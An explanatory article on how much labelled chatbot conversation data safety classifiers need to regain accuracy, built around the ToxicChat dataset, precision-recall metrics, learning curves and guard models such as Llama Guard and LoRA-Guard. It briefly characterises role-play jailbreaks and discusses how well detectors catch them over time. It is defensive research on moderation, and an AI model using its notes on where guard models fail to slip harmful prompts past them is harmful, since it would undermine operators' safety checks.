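# How much labelled chatbot data a safety classifier needs to regain its accuracy on real conversations

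## What does a safety classifier lose on real conversations, and how is recovery measured?

A safety classifier, or guard model, is a program that labels a user's message to a chatbot, or the chatbot's reply, as harmful or safe. Most classifiers produce a score and flag the message if the score passes a threshold. The operator can block a flagged message, log it or send it to a human reviewer. Developers train these classifiers on labelled examples. Labelled chatbot conversations are scarce, so many of the examples are instead social media comments, prompts that annotators wrote or text that a language model generated.

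A classifier with this kind of training can score well on test examples from its own sources and badly on live conversations. In *ToxicChat*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) ran OpenAI's moderation service on real prompts from a public chatbot and found that it caught 11.7% of the toxic ones. Newer models still have this problem. *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (2026), a team's account of a shared task on safety classification, reports the same kind of failure on texts that were not chatbot traffic. A fine-tuned multilingual model scored 0.834 on validation data and 0.448 on the test set. A chatbot operator therefore needs to know how much of the lost accuracy a few thousand labelled conversations from its own chatbot can recover.

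### Why the training data and the live chatbot differ

In machine learning this is a problem of domain adaptation, where a classifier trained on one domain (the source) has to work in another (the target). *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (Kouw and Loog, 2018) describes three simple cases, covariate, prior and concept shift, and *A Primer on Domain Adaptation* (Lemberger and Panico, 2020) covers the same three. For a safety classifier, these are changes in the language of the inputs, the prevalence of harm (the share of conversations that are harmful) and the labelling policy (the rules that decide what counts as harmful), respectively.

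The language differs because people use chatbots to ask questions and give instructions, which they do less on social networks. Lin and colleagues give the example of a polite request for a ranking of races by IQ, which contains no abusive words. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2023) describe the same mismatch at OpenAI in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*. The inputs in their production traffic were much longer than the texts in public datasets, which often came from Wikipedia and Twitter, and users often pasted worked examples before their request. One version of their model gave high hate scores to anything containing a "#", probably because so many of its hateful training examples were short tweets.

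Harmful examples are less prevalent in live traffic than in datasets because people who build datasets seek them out. Markov and colleagues found self-harm in 0.04% of sampled user prompts and threatening hate in 0.017%. A classifier trained on a much higher share of harmful examples may flag too readily when harm is this rare, though adjusting its threshold can correct some of this without retraining.

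A classifier can also lose accuracy because the new data was labelled under a different policy, though it may still be right by its own rules. Perspective API, a widely used scoring service for online comments, defines toxicity as rudeness "likely to make people leave a discussion". That definition suits a comment section but is nearly useless for a request to a chatbot, where there is no discussion to leave. As Markov and colleagues expected, their own model did better than Perspective on data labelled under OpenAI's categories, while Perspective did better on comments labelled for toxicity under definitions like its own.

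In a real deployment the three differences usually occur together, and a single drop in score does not show which of them caused it. A steady benchmark score does not rule them out either. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a guard model in production at the company Sangfor. The model scored low at first on test sets from Sangfor's own traffic and improved over successive versions, while its scores on general benchmarks held steady. The early scores were low partly because the test sets consist largely of harmful messages the model had let through and harmless ones it had wrongly flagged, so results on them are a poor measure of its average performance.

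### Four datasets

Lin and colleagues built ToxicChat, the founding dataset for this subject, from a random sample of what users typed into the public demo of Vicuna, an open-source chatbot, between 30 March and 12 April 2023. They kept only the first message of each conversation and removed non-English text, prompts of fewer than three words and personal information. The dataset has 10,166 prompts, of which 7.1% are toxic. A separate label marks the 1.75% of prompts that are jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick the chatbot into breaking its rules.

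Four of the researchers annotated the prompts themselves. They based their policy on a 2019 scheme for offensive language on social media, so even this dataset's labels partly reflect the older social media tradition. To save work, they first ran the prompts through Perspective API and treated everything that scored below about 0.04 as non-toxic without reading it. In a trial on 720 prompts, this filter would have missed one of 48 toxic examples. That rate is low, but so few cases give only a rough estimate, and the toxic prompts that Perspective scores lowest are probably the ones least like social media. Two annotators reviewed each remaining prompt, the group discussed every disagreement, and they used GPT-4 to recheck prompts marked non-toxic. In total, Lin and colleagues labelled 5,634 of the 10,166 prompts by hand. They split the whole set at random into a training half and a test half,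 and computed their scores on the human-annotated part of the test half.

Three other datasets recur in this literature.

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) collected one million conversations with 25 language models for the *LMSYS-Chat-1M* dataset. The conversations came from about 210,000 IP addresses on the Vicuna demo and the Chatbot Arena website between April and August 2023. OpenAI's moderation service provided the safety labels, flagging about 5% of the conversations.

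Between April 2023 and May 2024, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) collected WildChat, a dataset of 1,039,785 conversations with ChatGPT, by offering free access to people who agreed to share their transcripts. Two automatic classifiers, OpenAI's moderation service and the open-source tool Detoxify, labelled the conversations.

Markov and colleagues released the OpenAI moderation evaluation set with their paper. Its 1,680 texts come from the web archive CommonCrawl and from language models, and none come from production traffic. The labels follow OpenAI's own eight categories of undesired content.

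Of the four, only ToxicChat combines real chatbot prompts with human labels, which is why so much of the evidence comes from one small demo in the spring of 2023. The OpenAI set is carefully labelled, but *ShieldGemma* (2024) notes that its style matches neither user prompts nor model output. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) still uses both ToxicChat and the OpenAI set as benchmarks for a new guard model, and *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) still relies on the OpenAI set.

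The two large collections, WildChat and LMSYS, have the opposite weakness, because their labels come from automated tools. A classifier trained on those labels also learns to miss what the tools miss, which seems to be a lot. In WildChat, OpenAI's service flagged 6.05% of user messages and Detoxify flagged 8.12%, but only 3.73% were flagged by both. Zhao and colleagues checked messages that only one tool had flagged and found that most were toxic, so each tool missed many that the other caught. Zheng and colleagues likewise warn that OpenAI's service may have missed much of the harmful content in the LMSYS data. The LMSYS conversations are real but may not be typical, because *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes them as evaluation sessions, in which users probe and compare models.

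ToxicChat was split at random, so its training and test halves come from the same two weeks of the same demo. Users of such services also copy jailbreaks from one another. Zhao and colleagues found a single jailbreak text 3,903 times in WildChat, from 211 users. If near-copies appear in both halves of ToxicChat, a classifier can get part of its test score by recognising them. The test half therefore measures the effect of training under close to ideal conditions.

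### Precision, recall and the trouble with prevalence

Plain accuracy is useless when harm is rare. In 1,000 chats with 71 toxic ones, roughly the ToxicChat rate, a classifier that never flags anything is right 92.9% of the time. Researchers therefore use measures that concentrate on the harmful class, for which Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, set out the formulas:

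- Precision is the share of flagged messages that are truly harmful.
- Recall is the share of harmful messages that the classifier flags.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Lin and colleagues report a precision of 84.3% and a recall of 11.7% for OpenAI's moderation service. At those rates, it would catch about 8 of the 71 toxic chats in the earlier example of 1,000 and raise one or two false alarms. The service was seldom wrong when it flagged something, but it flagged very little. Its F1 is about 20.6 (on a scale of 100), far below the ordinary average of precision and recall, because a harmonic mean stays close to the smaller figure. A small language model that they trained on ToxicChat had a precision of 75.9% and a recall of 68.7%, for an F1 of 72.1. It would catch about 49 of the toxic chats, with 15 or 16 false alarms.

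F1 describes a classifier at one threshold. The AUPRC summarises its performance over all thresholds, as the area under the curve that plots precision against recall as the threshold is lowered. A perfect classifier scores 1, while one that assigns scores at random gets an AUPRC equal to the prevalence, as Saito and Rehmsmeier point out. AUPRCs from datasets with different prevalences are therefore not directly comparable.

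The cause is precision. False alarms come from the harmless messages, so the more harmless messages there are, the more false alarms a classifier raises for each harmful message it catches. The better classifier in the example wrongly flags about 1.7% of harmless chats. Suppose that this rate and its recall stay fixed, and only the prevalence changes:

| Toxic chats per 1,000 | Caught | False alarms | Precision | F1 |
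|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 17 | 29% | 41 |
| 71 | 49 | 15 or 16 | 76% | 72 |
| 310 | 213 | 12 | 95% | 80 |

The classifier is the same in every row. The last row is close to the OpenAI moderation set, where 522 of the 1,680 texts are harmful according to *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024). A random classifier would get an AUPRC of about 0.31 on that set and about 0.07 at ToxicChat's overall rate of harmful texts. *AEGIS* (2024) lists an AUPRC of 0.856 for OpenAI's moderation service on OpenAI's own set and 0.588 on ToxicChat. Some of that fall would have happened even if the service were just as skilled on ToxicChat, but the two numbers alone don't show how much.

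Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, used simulations to test whether subtracting the random baseline, or dividing by it, corrects for this. Neither worked, because the effect of prevalence depends on the shape of each classifier's curve. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) argues that dependence on prevalence is generally undesirable when comparing models. The safe comparison is between two classifiers, or one classifier before and after training, on the same test set.

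It is uncertain what share of the prompts behind ToxicChat's own scores were toxic. Every toxic label lies in the human-annotated part, so about 13% of the prompts there are toxic, against 7.1% overall. Lin and colleagues describe leaving the filtered prompts out of the scoring. They expected this to make little or no difference, which is reasonable for a classifier that would not have flagged those prompts anyway. But the published result for HateBERT, a model trained on posts from banned Reddit communities, does not fit that procedure. Its precision of 6.3% and recall of 77.3% imply about 12 flagged prompts for every toxic one, while the annotated part has fewer than 8 prompts in total for every toxic one. HateBERT's scores, at least, must therefore cover a wider set, presumably the whole test half. This does not cast doubt on a gap as wide as 20.6 against 72.1, but it is a reason to distrust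 small differences.

### The recovered share

Raw gains are hard to compare between classifiers that start from different places. A natural remedy is to express the gain as a share of what there was to win:

recovered share = (adapted score − unadapted score) / (best attainable score − unadapted score)

The adapted score is the classifier's score after training on conversations from the chatbot in question. The ratio is similar to "performance gap recovered", a measure used in research on whether weak models can supervise stronger ones. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives the formula for that measure and credits it to Burns and colleagues. Researchers in that field can measure the best attainable score by training the strong model on correct labels, but for safety classifiers it is rarely known because people disagree about which labels are correct.

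The ToxicChat annotators agreed on 96.11% of the trial prompts, but this figure makes their disagreement easy to underestimate because much of the agreement could occur by chance. Two people who each marked 7.22% of prompts as toxic at random would agree on about 87%. If the published figure is agreement between pairs, the annotators achieved about 71% of the possible agreement beyond chance. Human labels in *WildGuard* (2024), a later guard-model project, score between 0.50 and 0.72 on Fleiss' kappa, which also corrects for chance agreement.

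In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) tested a hypothetical oracle that predicts the majority label of every comment in a well-known toxicity dataset. When they compared its predictions with the settled opinions of individual annotators, its ROC AUC (the probability of ranking a random toxic comment above a random harmless one) was only 0.73. The oracle would score perfectly against the majority labels, so the highest score a classifier can reach depends on whose judgement it is meant to match.

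More training does not necessarily help with the contested cases. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) compares three ways of training on posts at the boundary between hateful and merely offensive. None recovered accuracy there, which the paper attributes to unreliable labels. Estimating the ceiling statistically is also difficult. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) studies the related problem of labelling emotions and finds that the estimate changes substantially with the choice of estimator.

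Uncertainty about the best attainable score is tolerable when a classifier starts very low. Going from an F1 of 20.6 to 72.1 recovers 65% of the loss if the best attainable score is 100, and 87% if it is 80. (These two scores come from different models, so this is only an illustration. A proper measurement would compare one model before and after training.) The ratio can become almost meaningless when a classifier starts high. A guard model that improves from 70 to 74 has recovered 80% of its loss if the best attainable score is 75, but only 27% if it is 85. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) raises a related concern about small gaps, where chance variation in a small test set can distort the result. A recovered share therefore means little unless it is reported with the two raw scores and the assumed best score.

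## How far does training on one chatbot's conversations raise accuracy on that chatbot?

The small language model that reached an F1 of 72.1 on ToxicChat was one of eight that Lin and colleagues trained for comparison. All eight started as identical copies of RoBERTa-base, which has 125 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The researchers fine-tuned each copy on different data and tested it on the test half of ToxicChat, so differences in score come from the training data.

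Six copies were each trained on a different outside dataset. HSTA contains tweets annotated for hate speech, Jigsaw contains online comments, and ToxiGen contains statements that GPT-3 generated. RealToxicPrompts contains sentences from web pages, and ConvAbuse comes from conversations with three older conversational agents. The sixth is a set of film reviews rather than a toxicity dataset. The seventh copy was trained on all six datasets combined, and the eighth on the training half of ToxicChat.

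The researchers cut the larger datasets down (HSTA went from 31,935 tweets to 8,000), so ToxicChat had no great advantage in size. Its training half has about 5,080 prompts, of which only about 360 are toxic at the dataset's overall rate. Lin and colleagues repeated every training run with five random seeds and averaged the results:

| Training data | Precision | Recall | F1 | Jailbreak recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
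| Film reviews | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| HSTA | 22.6 | 15.9 | 18.6 | 7.9 |
| Jigsaw | 57.1 | 19.0 | 28.4 | 4.7 |
| ToxiGen | 20.4 | 61.3 | 30.5 | 80.0 |
| All six combined | 50.2 | 37.2 | 42.7 | 5.1 |
| RealToxicPrompts | 36.9 | 67.5 | 47.7 | 37.7 |
| ConvAbuse | 59.5 | 46.7 | 51.6 | 32.3 |
| ToxicChat | 75.9 | 68.7 | 72.1 | 83.5 |

Training on ToxicChat gave an F1 about 20 points higher than training on ConvAbuse, the best outside dataset, and 29 points higher than training on the outside datasets combined. The lead over ConvAbuse is less certain, because the ConvAbuse model's F1 had a standard deviation of 8.0 across seeds, against 1.2 for the ToxicChat model. ConvAbuse probably came closest because it is the only outside dataset in which people talk to a machine. The combined model scored lower than two of the models trained on a single outside dataset, but its training data included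 film reviews, and a better mixture could probably be assembled.

Some of the gain from training on ToxicChat comes from fewer false alarms. The model trained on RealToxicPrompts caught almost the same share of toxic prompts as the ToxicChat model, but with less than half the precision. It raised about 115 false alarms for every 100 toxic prompts in the test data, compared with about 22 for the ToxicChat model.

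Lin and colleagues also tried training on the chatbot's replies, reasoning that a refusal or a toxic answer would reveal the user's intent. A model trained only on replies scored 63.3. One trained on both prompts and replies scored 72.6, no real improvement over training on prompts alone.

### Jailbreaks make up much of the gain

Jailbreak recall is the share of jailbreak prompts that a model flags as toxic. The combined model caught 37.2% of toxic prompts but only 5.1% of jailbreaks, while the ToxicChat model caught 83.5% of jailbreaks. A typical jailbreak in this dataset tells the chatbot to play a character with no ethical restrictions, and it may contain no offensive words. A classifier can learn little about that pattern from tweets and online comments. The ToxiGen model caught 80.0% of jailbreaks, but it did so by flagging about three prompts for every toxic one in the test data, so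 many of the prompts it flagged were not toxic.

If every jailbreak also has the toxic label, as the paper's description implies, about a quarter of the toxic prompts are jailbreaks (1.75% of all prompts, out of 7.1%). Out of every 100 toxic prompts, the ToxicChat model catches about 31 more than the combined model, and about 19 of those 31 are jailbreaks. On the other toxic prompts, its recall is roughly 64%, against 48% for the combined model. That is still a substantial improvement, but more than half of the extra catches are jailbreaks, which the outside datasets lack.

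Some of this is due to labelling policy. ToxicChat's annotators marked jailbreak attempts whether or not the chatbot complied. *CourtGuard* (2026) re-examines the labels under a policy that judges the chatbot's response, and many of its disagreements with ToxicChat come from that difference. Under the response-based policy, a jailbreak that the chatbot refused is safe, and so is a prompt whose response is missing. A classifier trained on ToxicChat therefore learns both the annotators' conventions and the way people write to chatbots, and the RoBERTa experiment cannot separate the two. An operator that labels its own traffic gets both benefits, but it would gain less if the classifier's original training already followed its policy.

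### Larger models trained on the same data

Lin and colleagues did not try for the best possible score, and later models trained on the same half do better. LMSYS's *ToxicChat-T5-Large Model Card* describes one that the dataset's developers trained in January 2024. It is a fine-tuned version of T5-large, which has about 738 million parameters, and it outputs "positive" for a toxic prompt and "negative" for a harmless one. On a revised release of the dataset, it had an F1 of 82.2 and an AUPRC of 0.885. OpenAI's moderation service, as updated that month, had an AUPRC of 0.631 on the same test set.

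Intel built Toxic Prompt RoBERTa by training RoBERTa-base first on a Jigsaw dataset of online comments and then on ToxicChat. The model has an F1 of 78.7 and an AUPRC of 0.855. *Occam's Sheath* (2024), an article about the project, compares three versions. The version trained on Jigsaw alone labelled nearly everything in the ToxicChat test set non-toxic. The version trained on both datasets caught only 1.6% more toxic prompts than the version trained on ToxicChat alone, so almost all of the improvement came from ToxicChat's few thousand prompts.

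Intel's F1 is more than six points above the 72.1 that Lin and colleagues got from the same base model. The Jigsaw data can't explain much of the gap. The two teams may have used different releases of the labels, different training settings or different parts of the test half. Whatever the reason, a six-point gap between papers on this benchmark is weak evidence that one model is better than the other.

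The highest AUPRCs come from LoRA-Guard (Elesedy, Esperança and colleagues, 2024), a method for building a guard model small enough for a phone that already runs a chatbot. It reuses the chatbot as the classifier and trains only a small add-on, using low-rank adaptation (LoRA).

A language model consists largely of matrices of weights. Ordinary fine-tuning changes every entry of a matrix W. Low-rank adaptation freezes W and replaces it in the calculation with

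W + (α/r) · A · B

where α is a fixed scaling constant. If W has m rows and n columns, A has m rows and r columns, and B has r rows and n columns. Training changes only A and B. B starts at zero, so the model's behaviour is unchanged at first.

A small r reduces the number of parameters to train. A typical matrix in Llama 2 7B, one of the chatbots in the study, has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16.8 million entries. With r = 8, A and B together have 65,536 entries, about 0.4% as many. Elesedy and colleagues adapt 64 such matrices and add a small output layer that turns the result into a harmfulness score, for a total of 4.2 million trained parameters. To answer the user, the phone switches the add-on off and runs the original chatbot.

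They trained on 4,096 ToxicChat conversations, prompt and reply together, and used another 986 to choose the best settings. To offset the rarity of toxic examples, they gave each one about 13 times the weight of a harmless one. The table lists the median of three runs for each LoRA-Guard model, next to the other models trained on the same half:

| Model | Parameters | F1 | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
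| RoBERTa-base (Lin and colleagues) | 125 million | 72.1 | not reported |
| Toxic Prompt RoBERTa (Intel) | 125 million | 78.7 | 0.855 |
| ToxicChat-T5-Large (LMSYS) | 738 million | 82.2 | 0.885 |
| LoRA-Guard on TinyLlama | 1.1 billion | 77 | 0.88 |
| LoRA-Guard on Llama 2 | 7 billion | 81 | 0.91 |
| LoRA-Guard on Llama 3 | 8 billion | 83 | 0.90 |

Model size makes surprisingly little difference. Llama 3 is 64 times as large as RoBERTa-base, but its AUPRC is less than 0.05 higher. Going from 1.1 to 7 billion parameters adds 0.03, which is no more than the spread between repeated runs of one model. Poor training settings have a much larger effect. With r = 128 and small batches, the median AUPRC of the Llama 2 version fell to 0.74, and its three runs differed by as much as 0.74.

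Model size matters more when less of the model is trained. When Elesedy and colleagues froze the chatbot and trained only a linear output layer, the best AUPRC was 0.62 for TinyLlama, 0.75 for Llama 2 and 0.77 for Llama 3. The larger models' representations of prompts apparently already separate much of the toxic material, and adapting TinyLlama's internal weights makes up most of the difference.

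In the original experiment, the RoBERTa model trained on ToxicChat had the same share of toxic prompts in its training data as in the test data, so some of its lead in F1 might come from a better-placed threshold. But AUPRC, which does not depend on a single threshold, also rises in these experiments. Elesedy and colleagues cite an earlier result in which fine-tuning Meta's guard model, Llama Guard, on the training half of ToxicChat raised its AUPRC on that dataset from 0.63 to about 0.81. In-domain training therefore improves how the model ranks prompts, which changing the threshold cannot do.

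For a rough before-and-after comparison on one model, there is Llama 3. When Elesedy and colleagues simply asked it whether a conversation described harmful behaviour, it scored an F1 of 44. After LoRA training it scored 83. That is 70% of the distance to a perfect score, although a one-line question with no written policy is a weak starting point. (A later version of the paper trains on a different dataset instead, and Elesedy and colleagues there call the results on ToxicChat "quite poor".)

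The recovered share for the original RoBERTa experiment is lower. If we treat the ConvAbuse model as the unadapted classifier and assume a perfect score is attainable, training on ToxicChat recovered 42% of the loss. The later F1 of 83 suggests that the best attainable score is at least 83. If it is exactly 83, the recovered share is 65%. The 65% figure is approximate because the labels were revised between releases.

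### ToxicChat as one ingredient among many

Developers of newer guard models often put ToxicChat's training examples into a much larger mixture. In *GuardReasoner*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on 127,544 examples from four datasets. They had GPT-4o write a chain of reasoning that led to each example's known label, then trained their models to reason in the same way before giving a verdict. ToxicChat supplied 2,801 of the examples (2.2%), presumably the hand-labelled ones.

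The three models score 72.4, 78.2 and 78.8 on ToxicChat, from smallest to largest. The largest about matches Intel's RoBERTa, which has one sixty-fourth of the parameters and learned from no other chatbot data. Strong models with no special training on ToxicChat were not far behind. In the same comparison, WildGuard scored 70.8, and GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024, scored 73.4 when told to reason step by step. The gain of 20 to 29 points in the RoBERTa experiment was measured from a low base, so an operator who starts with a good modern guard model should expect a smaller gain.

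Liu and colleagues do not report an ablation that directly shows how much of GuardReasoner's score comes from those 2,801 examples, and no other guard-model developer appears to have published one. Liu and colleagues do report results for several sizes of training set, as evidence that more data helps. One size, 124,743, is exactly the full set minus the ToxicChat examples, and the other two reduced sizes each match the removal of one other dataset. The comparison therefore seems to be an ablation by dataset, though the paper doesn't describe it as one.

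On that reading, removing ToxicChat lowers the average F1 by 0.35 points for the smallest model, 0.52 for the middle one and 0.22 for the largest. The average covers six benchmarks weighted by size, and ToxicChat accounts for about 41% of the weight. If the other five scores stayed the same, F1 on ToxicChat would fall by about 0.5 to 1.3 points.

That is a tiny effect beside the gains from training on ToxicChat alone. The rest of the mixture may already have taught the models most of what ToxicChat could. Or 2,801 examples may have little influence among 125,000 others, in which case an operator would do better to train on its own conversations last, as Intel did. Losses on other benchmarks could also have offset a larger gain on ToxicChat in the average. The published figures are not enough to tell which explanation is right, and differences this small could be chance.

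Errors in the test labels may also be lowering the scores. Liu and colleagues sampled cases where their model disagreed with the original label and asked three annotators to relabel them while viewing the model's explanation. On the corrected labels, the 8-billion-parameter model's F1 on ToxicChat rose from 78.8 to 90.0, while GPT-4o's rose by only 4.5 points. The procedure favours Liu and colleagues' model, since the annotators reviewed only its apparent mistakes and saw its explanations. Still, the result suggests that a fair number of the remaining errors on ToxicChat are disputes about labels, which more training on the original labels would not resolve.

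A model with a good F1 can also perform poorly at the false-alarm rates that operators tolerate. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on the GuardReasoner data. When the model reasoned before answering, it caught 88.4% of toxic ToxicChat prompts but wrongly flagged 6.7% of harmless ones. It caught 58.0% when the threshold was raised to keep wrong flags to at most 3% of harmless prompts, and 27.3% when the limit was 1%. Chegini and colleagues attribute the drop to overconfidence. As the model reasons, its scores move towards 0 or 1 even when it is wrong, so a stricter threshold cannot separate its mistakes from its correct answers. Across their nine safety test sets, the model caught 40.0% of unsafe texts at the 1% limit when it answered immediately and 13.8% when it reasoned first.

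The plain RoBERTa from 2023 compares well with this. It caught 68.7% of toxic prompts and wrongly flagged between 1.7% and 3.2% of harmless ones, depending on which part of the test half its scores cover.

### Near-copies in the training and test halves

All of these in-domain scores come from ToxicChat's random split, which can put copies of the same jailbreak in both the training and test halves. Lin and colleagues don't mention removing duplicates when describing how they cleaned the data. Visitors to the Vicuna demo probably pasted in jailbreaks that were circulating online, as Zhao and colleagues found WildChat's users doing.

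If a jailbreak template occurs k times in the dataset, the chance that a given copy in the test half has at least one other copy in the training half is about 1 − (1/2)^(k−1). That is 50% for a template with two copies and 94% for one with five.

A hypothetical case gives a rough limit on how much copied jailbreaks inflate the scores. If the RoBERTa model's whole advantage on jailbreaks after training on ToxicChat came from copies, and it did no better than the combined model's 5.1% on new ones, its F1 would drop from 72 to about 58 with the same number of false alarms. It would still lead the combined model by 15 points, about half its original lead. Its lead over the ConvAbuse model would shrink to six points, which is within the variation between that model's own runs. The true effect is probably smaller, since a classifier trained on several role-play jailbreaks should recognise some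 new ones. But the calculation leaves out other near-copies, such as prompts that users resend with a few words changed.

Recognising copies has some value to an operator, because popular jailbreaks recur in live traffic and blocking them is useful for as long as they stay popular. A random split measures that benefit fairly for the weeks in which the data was collected. Measuring it for later weeks would require training on earlier conversations and scoring on later ones, with duplicates removed. Nobody appears to have published such a split of ToxicChat, and two weeks of data would be too short for a very informative one.

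*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) is the closest substitute for a direct test, though it uses other data. The researchers assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month and did not update it. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

That is a large relative increase, but the detector was still catching more than nine in ten jailbreaks, which suggests that training on old jailbreaks helps a classifier detect later ones. The test was easy, however. Many of the jailbreaks came from a website that collected them, and Piet and colleagues simulated their spread by sampling them each day according to users' votes, so a popular template could appear in the first month and again months later. The harmless prompts came from WildChat, so a detector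 could also have learned to tell the sources apart. The dataset also contains only general-purpose jailbreaks, whereas about three quarters of the toxic prompts in ToxicChat are of other kinds.

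## How does accuracy grow with more labels, and does it matter which conversations are labelled?

Nearly every ToxicChat classifier described so far was trained on the dataset's whole training half, about 5,000 prompts. An operator that has labelled nothing yet needs to know how much of the gain comes from the first few hundred labels and how much from the last few thousand. The usual way to find out is a learning curve, which plots accuracy against the number of labelled training examples.

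### Llama Guard's learning curve

The best-known curve of accuracy against number of labels for a guard model comes from Meta's *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023). The paper fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on about 10,500 examples, three quarters of a set that Meta's red team (staff who attack models to find their weaknesses) had labelled. About 48% of the prompts in that set were harmful under Meta's policy. The model had an AUPRC of 0.945 on Meta's own test prompts and 0.626 on ToxicChat, which was not in its training data.

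Llama Guard was fine-tuned further on 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of ToxicChat's training half, as was plain Llama 2 7B, which had no earlier training as a safety classifier. Llama Guard with 20% of the data (about 1,000 prompts, of which 70 to 80 are toxic) performed about as well as Llama 2 with all of it.

Inan and colleagues published the curve only as a graph, from which Elesedy and colleagues read full-data AUPRCs of 0.81 for Llama Guard and 0.78 for Llama 2. On those readings, the first 1,000 prompts raised Llama Guard's AUPRC by about 0.15, and the next 4,000 by about 0.03. If a perfect score is attainable, Llama Guard had closed 41% of the gap between its starting AUPRC and the best attainable one after 1,000 prompts, and 49% after 5,000. If the best attainable AUPRC is 0.91, the highest among the ToxicChat models in the previous section, the shares are 54% and 65%.

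This is the main evidence that a small number of labels can improve accuracy a lot, but it is weaker than it looks because Llama Guard had already learned from about 5,000 harmful prompts before it saw any of ToxicChat's. The policy was different but the task was similar, and the earlier training helped about as much as 4,000 ToxicChat prompts. For an operator that starts from a general-purpose model, the Llama 2 curve is a better guide.

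Retraining the same model can also change its score by more than the 0.03 that separates the two models. When Elesedy and colleagues trained their best Llama 2 version three times, the AUPRCs differed by 0.05. Inan and colleagues don't report how much their results vary between runs, so the true crossing point could easily be 10% or 50% of the data.

### Fitting a power law

Learning curves in machine learning often follow a power law:

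error(n) = a + b · n^(−c)

Here n is the number of labelled examples, and the error can be 1 minus the AUPRC. The constant a is the error that would remain with unlimited labels, b sets the size of the part that more labels can remove, and c sets how fast that part shrinks. Each doubling of n multiplies that part by 2^(−c), which cuts it by 29% if c is 0.5 but only 7% if c is 0.1. Plotting error − a against n on logarithmic axes gives a straight line with slope −c.

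An operator could fit the formula to results from a few hundred labels and predict what a few thousand would achieve. Llama Guard's curve has too few usable points for this. The formula has three unknowns, and only two points have usable values, an error of about 0.22 at 1,000 prompts and 0.19 at 5,000. The starting score can't serve as a third point because the formula gives an infinite error when n is zero.

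Very different curves pass through those two points. If a is 0, then c is about 0.09, and Llama Guard would reach an AUPRC of 0.90 after nearly six million labels. If a is 0.15, then c is about 0.35, and its AUPRC would never exceed 0.85. For ten times the present data, the two curves give similar values, 0.85 and 0.83. So the published points support a forecast of slow improvement over the next 45,000 labels, but they provide almost no information about the ceiling.

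Any ceiling estimated this way would also apply to only one training method. The LoRA-Guard version of Llama 2 reached 0.91 with slightly less of the same training half. The comparison with 0.78 is inexact, because LoRA-Guard had access to the chatbot's replies and used a revised release of the labels, but the gap of 0.13 is much larger than any gain Llama Guard made from the last 4,000 labels. Meta's curve may level off as much because of how the models were trained as because there was nothing left to learn.

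### Ten points on ToxicChat

*Toxicity Detection for Free* (Hu, Piet and colleagues, 2024) gives a more detailed curve. Its detector, MULI, works without fine-tuning a language model. MULI gives the user's prompt to a chatbot and, before the chatbot writes anything, reads the scores it assigns to every possible first token (a word or piece of a word) of its reply. A chatbot trained to refuse harmful requests tends to give "Sorry" or "Cannot" a higher score when the prompt is toxic, even if it then complies.

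Hu and colleagues rescale these scores into a vector f and compute

toxicity score = w · f + bias

Training sets the weights w to minimise the classification error plus a penalty, λ · Σ|wᵢ|, that pushes most of the weights to zero. The penalty matters because Llama 2's vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, far more than there are training prompts.

They trained the detector on ten amounts of ToxicChat data, eight of which are in the table. The numbers of toxic prompts are known for the smallest and largest sets, and the others are estimated from the toxic rate in the full training half. The last two columns give the share of toxic test prompts the detector catches when its threshold is set to wrongly flag 1% or 0.1% of harmless prompts.

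| Training prompts | Toxic among them | AUPRC | Caught at 1% | Caught at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.769 | 60.8% | 13.8% |
| 50 | about 4 | 0.808 | 63.8% | 32.0% |
| 100 | about 8 | 0.832 | 65.8% | 32.9% |
| 500 | about 38 | 0.850 | 66.9% | 30.1% |
| 1,000 | about 76 | 0.861 | 69.1% | 27.9% |
| 2,000 | about 151 | 0.878 | 73.8% | 32.3% |
| 4,000 | about 302 | 0.903 | 79.8% | 41.4% |
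| 5,082 | 384 | 0.913 | 81.2% | 42.5% |

Even with only one toxic example and nine harmless ones (the first row), the detector beat Llama Guard, which scored 0.70 in the same comparison. Inan and colleagues had measured 0.626 for Llama Guard, and the revised labels and different instructions to the model may explain the difference. Each size has only one result, so the detector might have done much worse with a different ten prompts.

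The detector can learn from so few labels because, like Llama Guard, it builds on a great deal of earlier safety work by others. Llama 2's developers had already trained the model to refuse, and the score for "Cannot" alone gives an AUPRC of 0.54 with no labels. When Hu and colleagues built the detector on GPT-2, an older model with no such training, it reached only 0.63, even with all 5,082 prompts.

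This curve can also be used to test the power law as a forecasting tool. Suppose an operator had measured the AUPRC only at 10, 100 and 1,000 prompts. The one power-law curve that passes through those three points has a = 0.113, b = 0.25 and c = 0.33, and it implies that no number of labels would raise the AUPRC above 0.887. The operator would have wrongly concluded that further labelling was nearly pointless, because the real detector had passed 0.887 by 4,000 prompts.

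It is unclear why the curve steepens after 1,000 prompts. The regression has to weigh tens of thousands of token scores, so it may need a lot of data before it can use the weaker signals. A less welcome possibility is that using more of a randomly chosen training half adds more near-copies of the jailbreaks in the test half.

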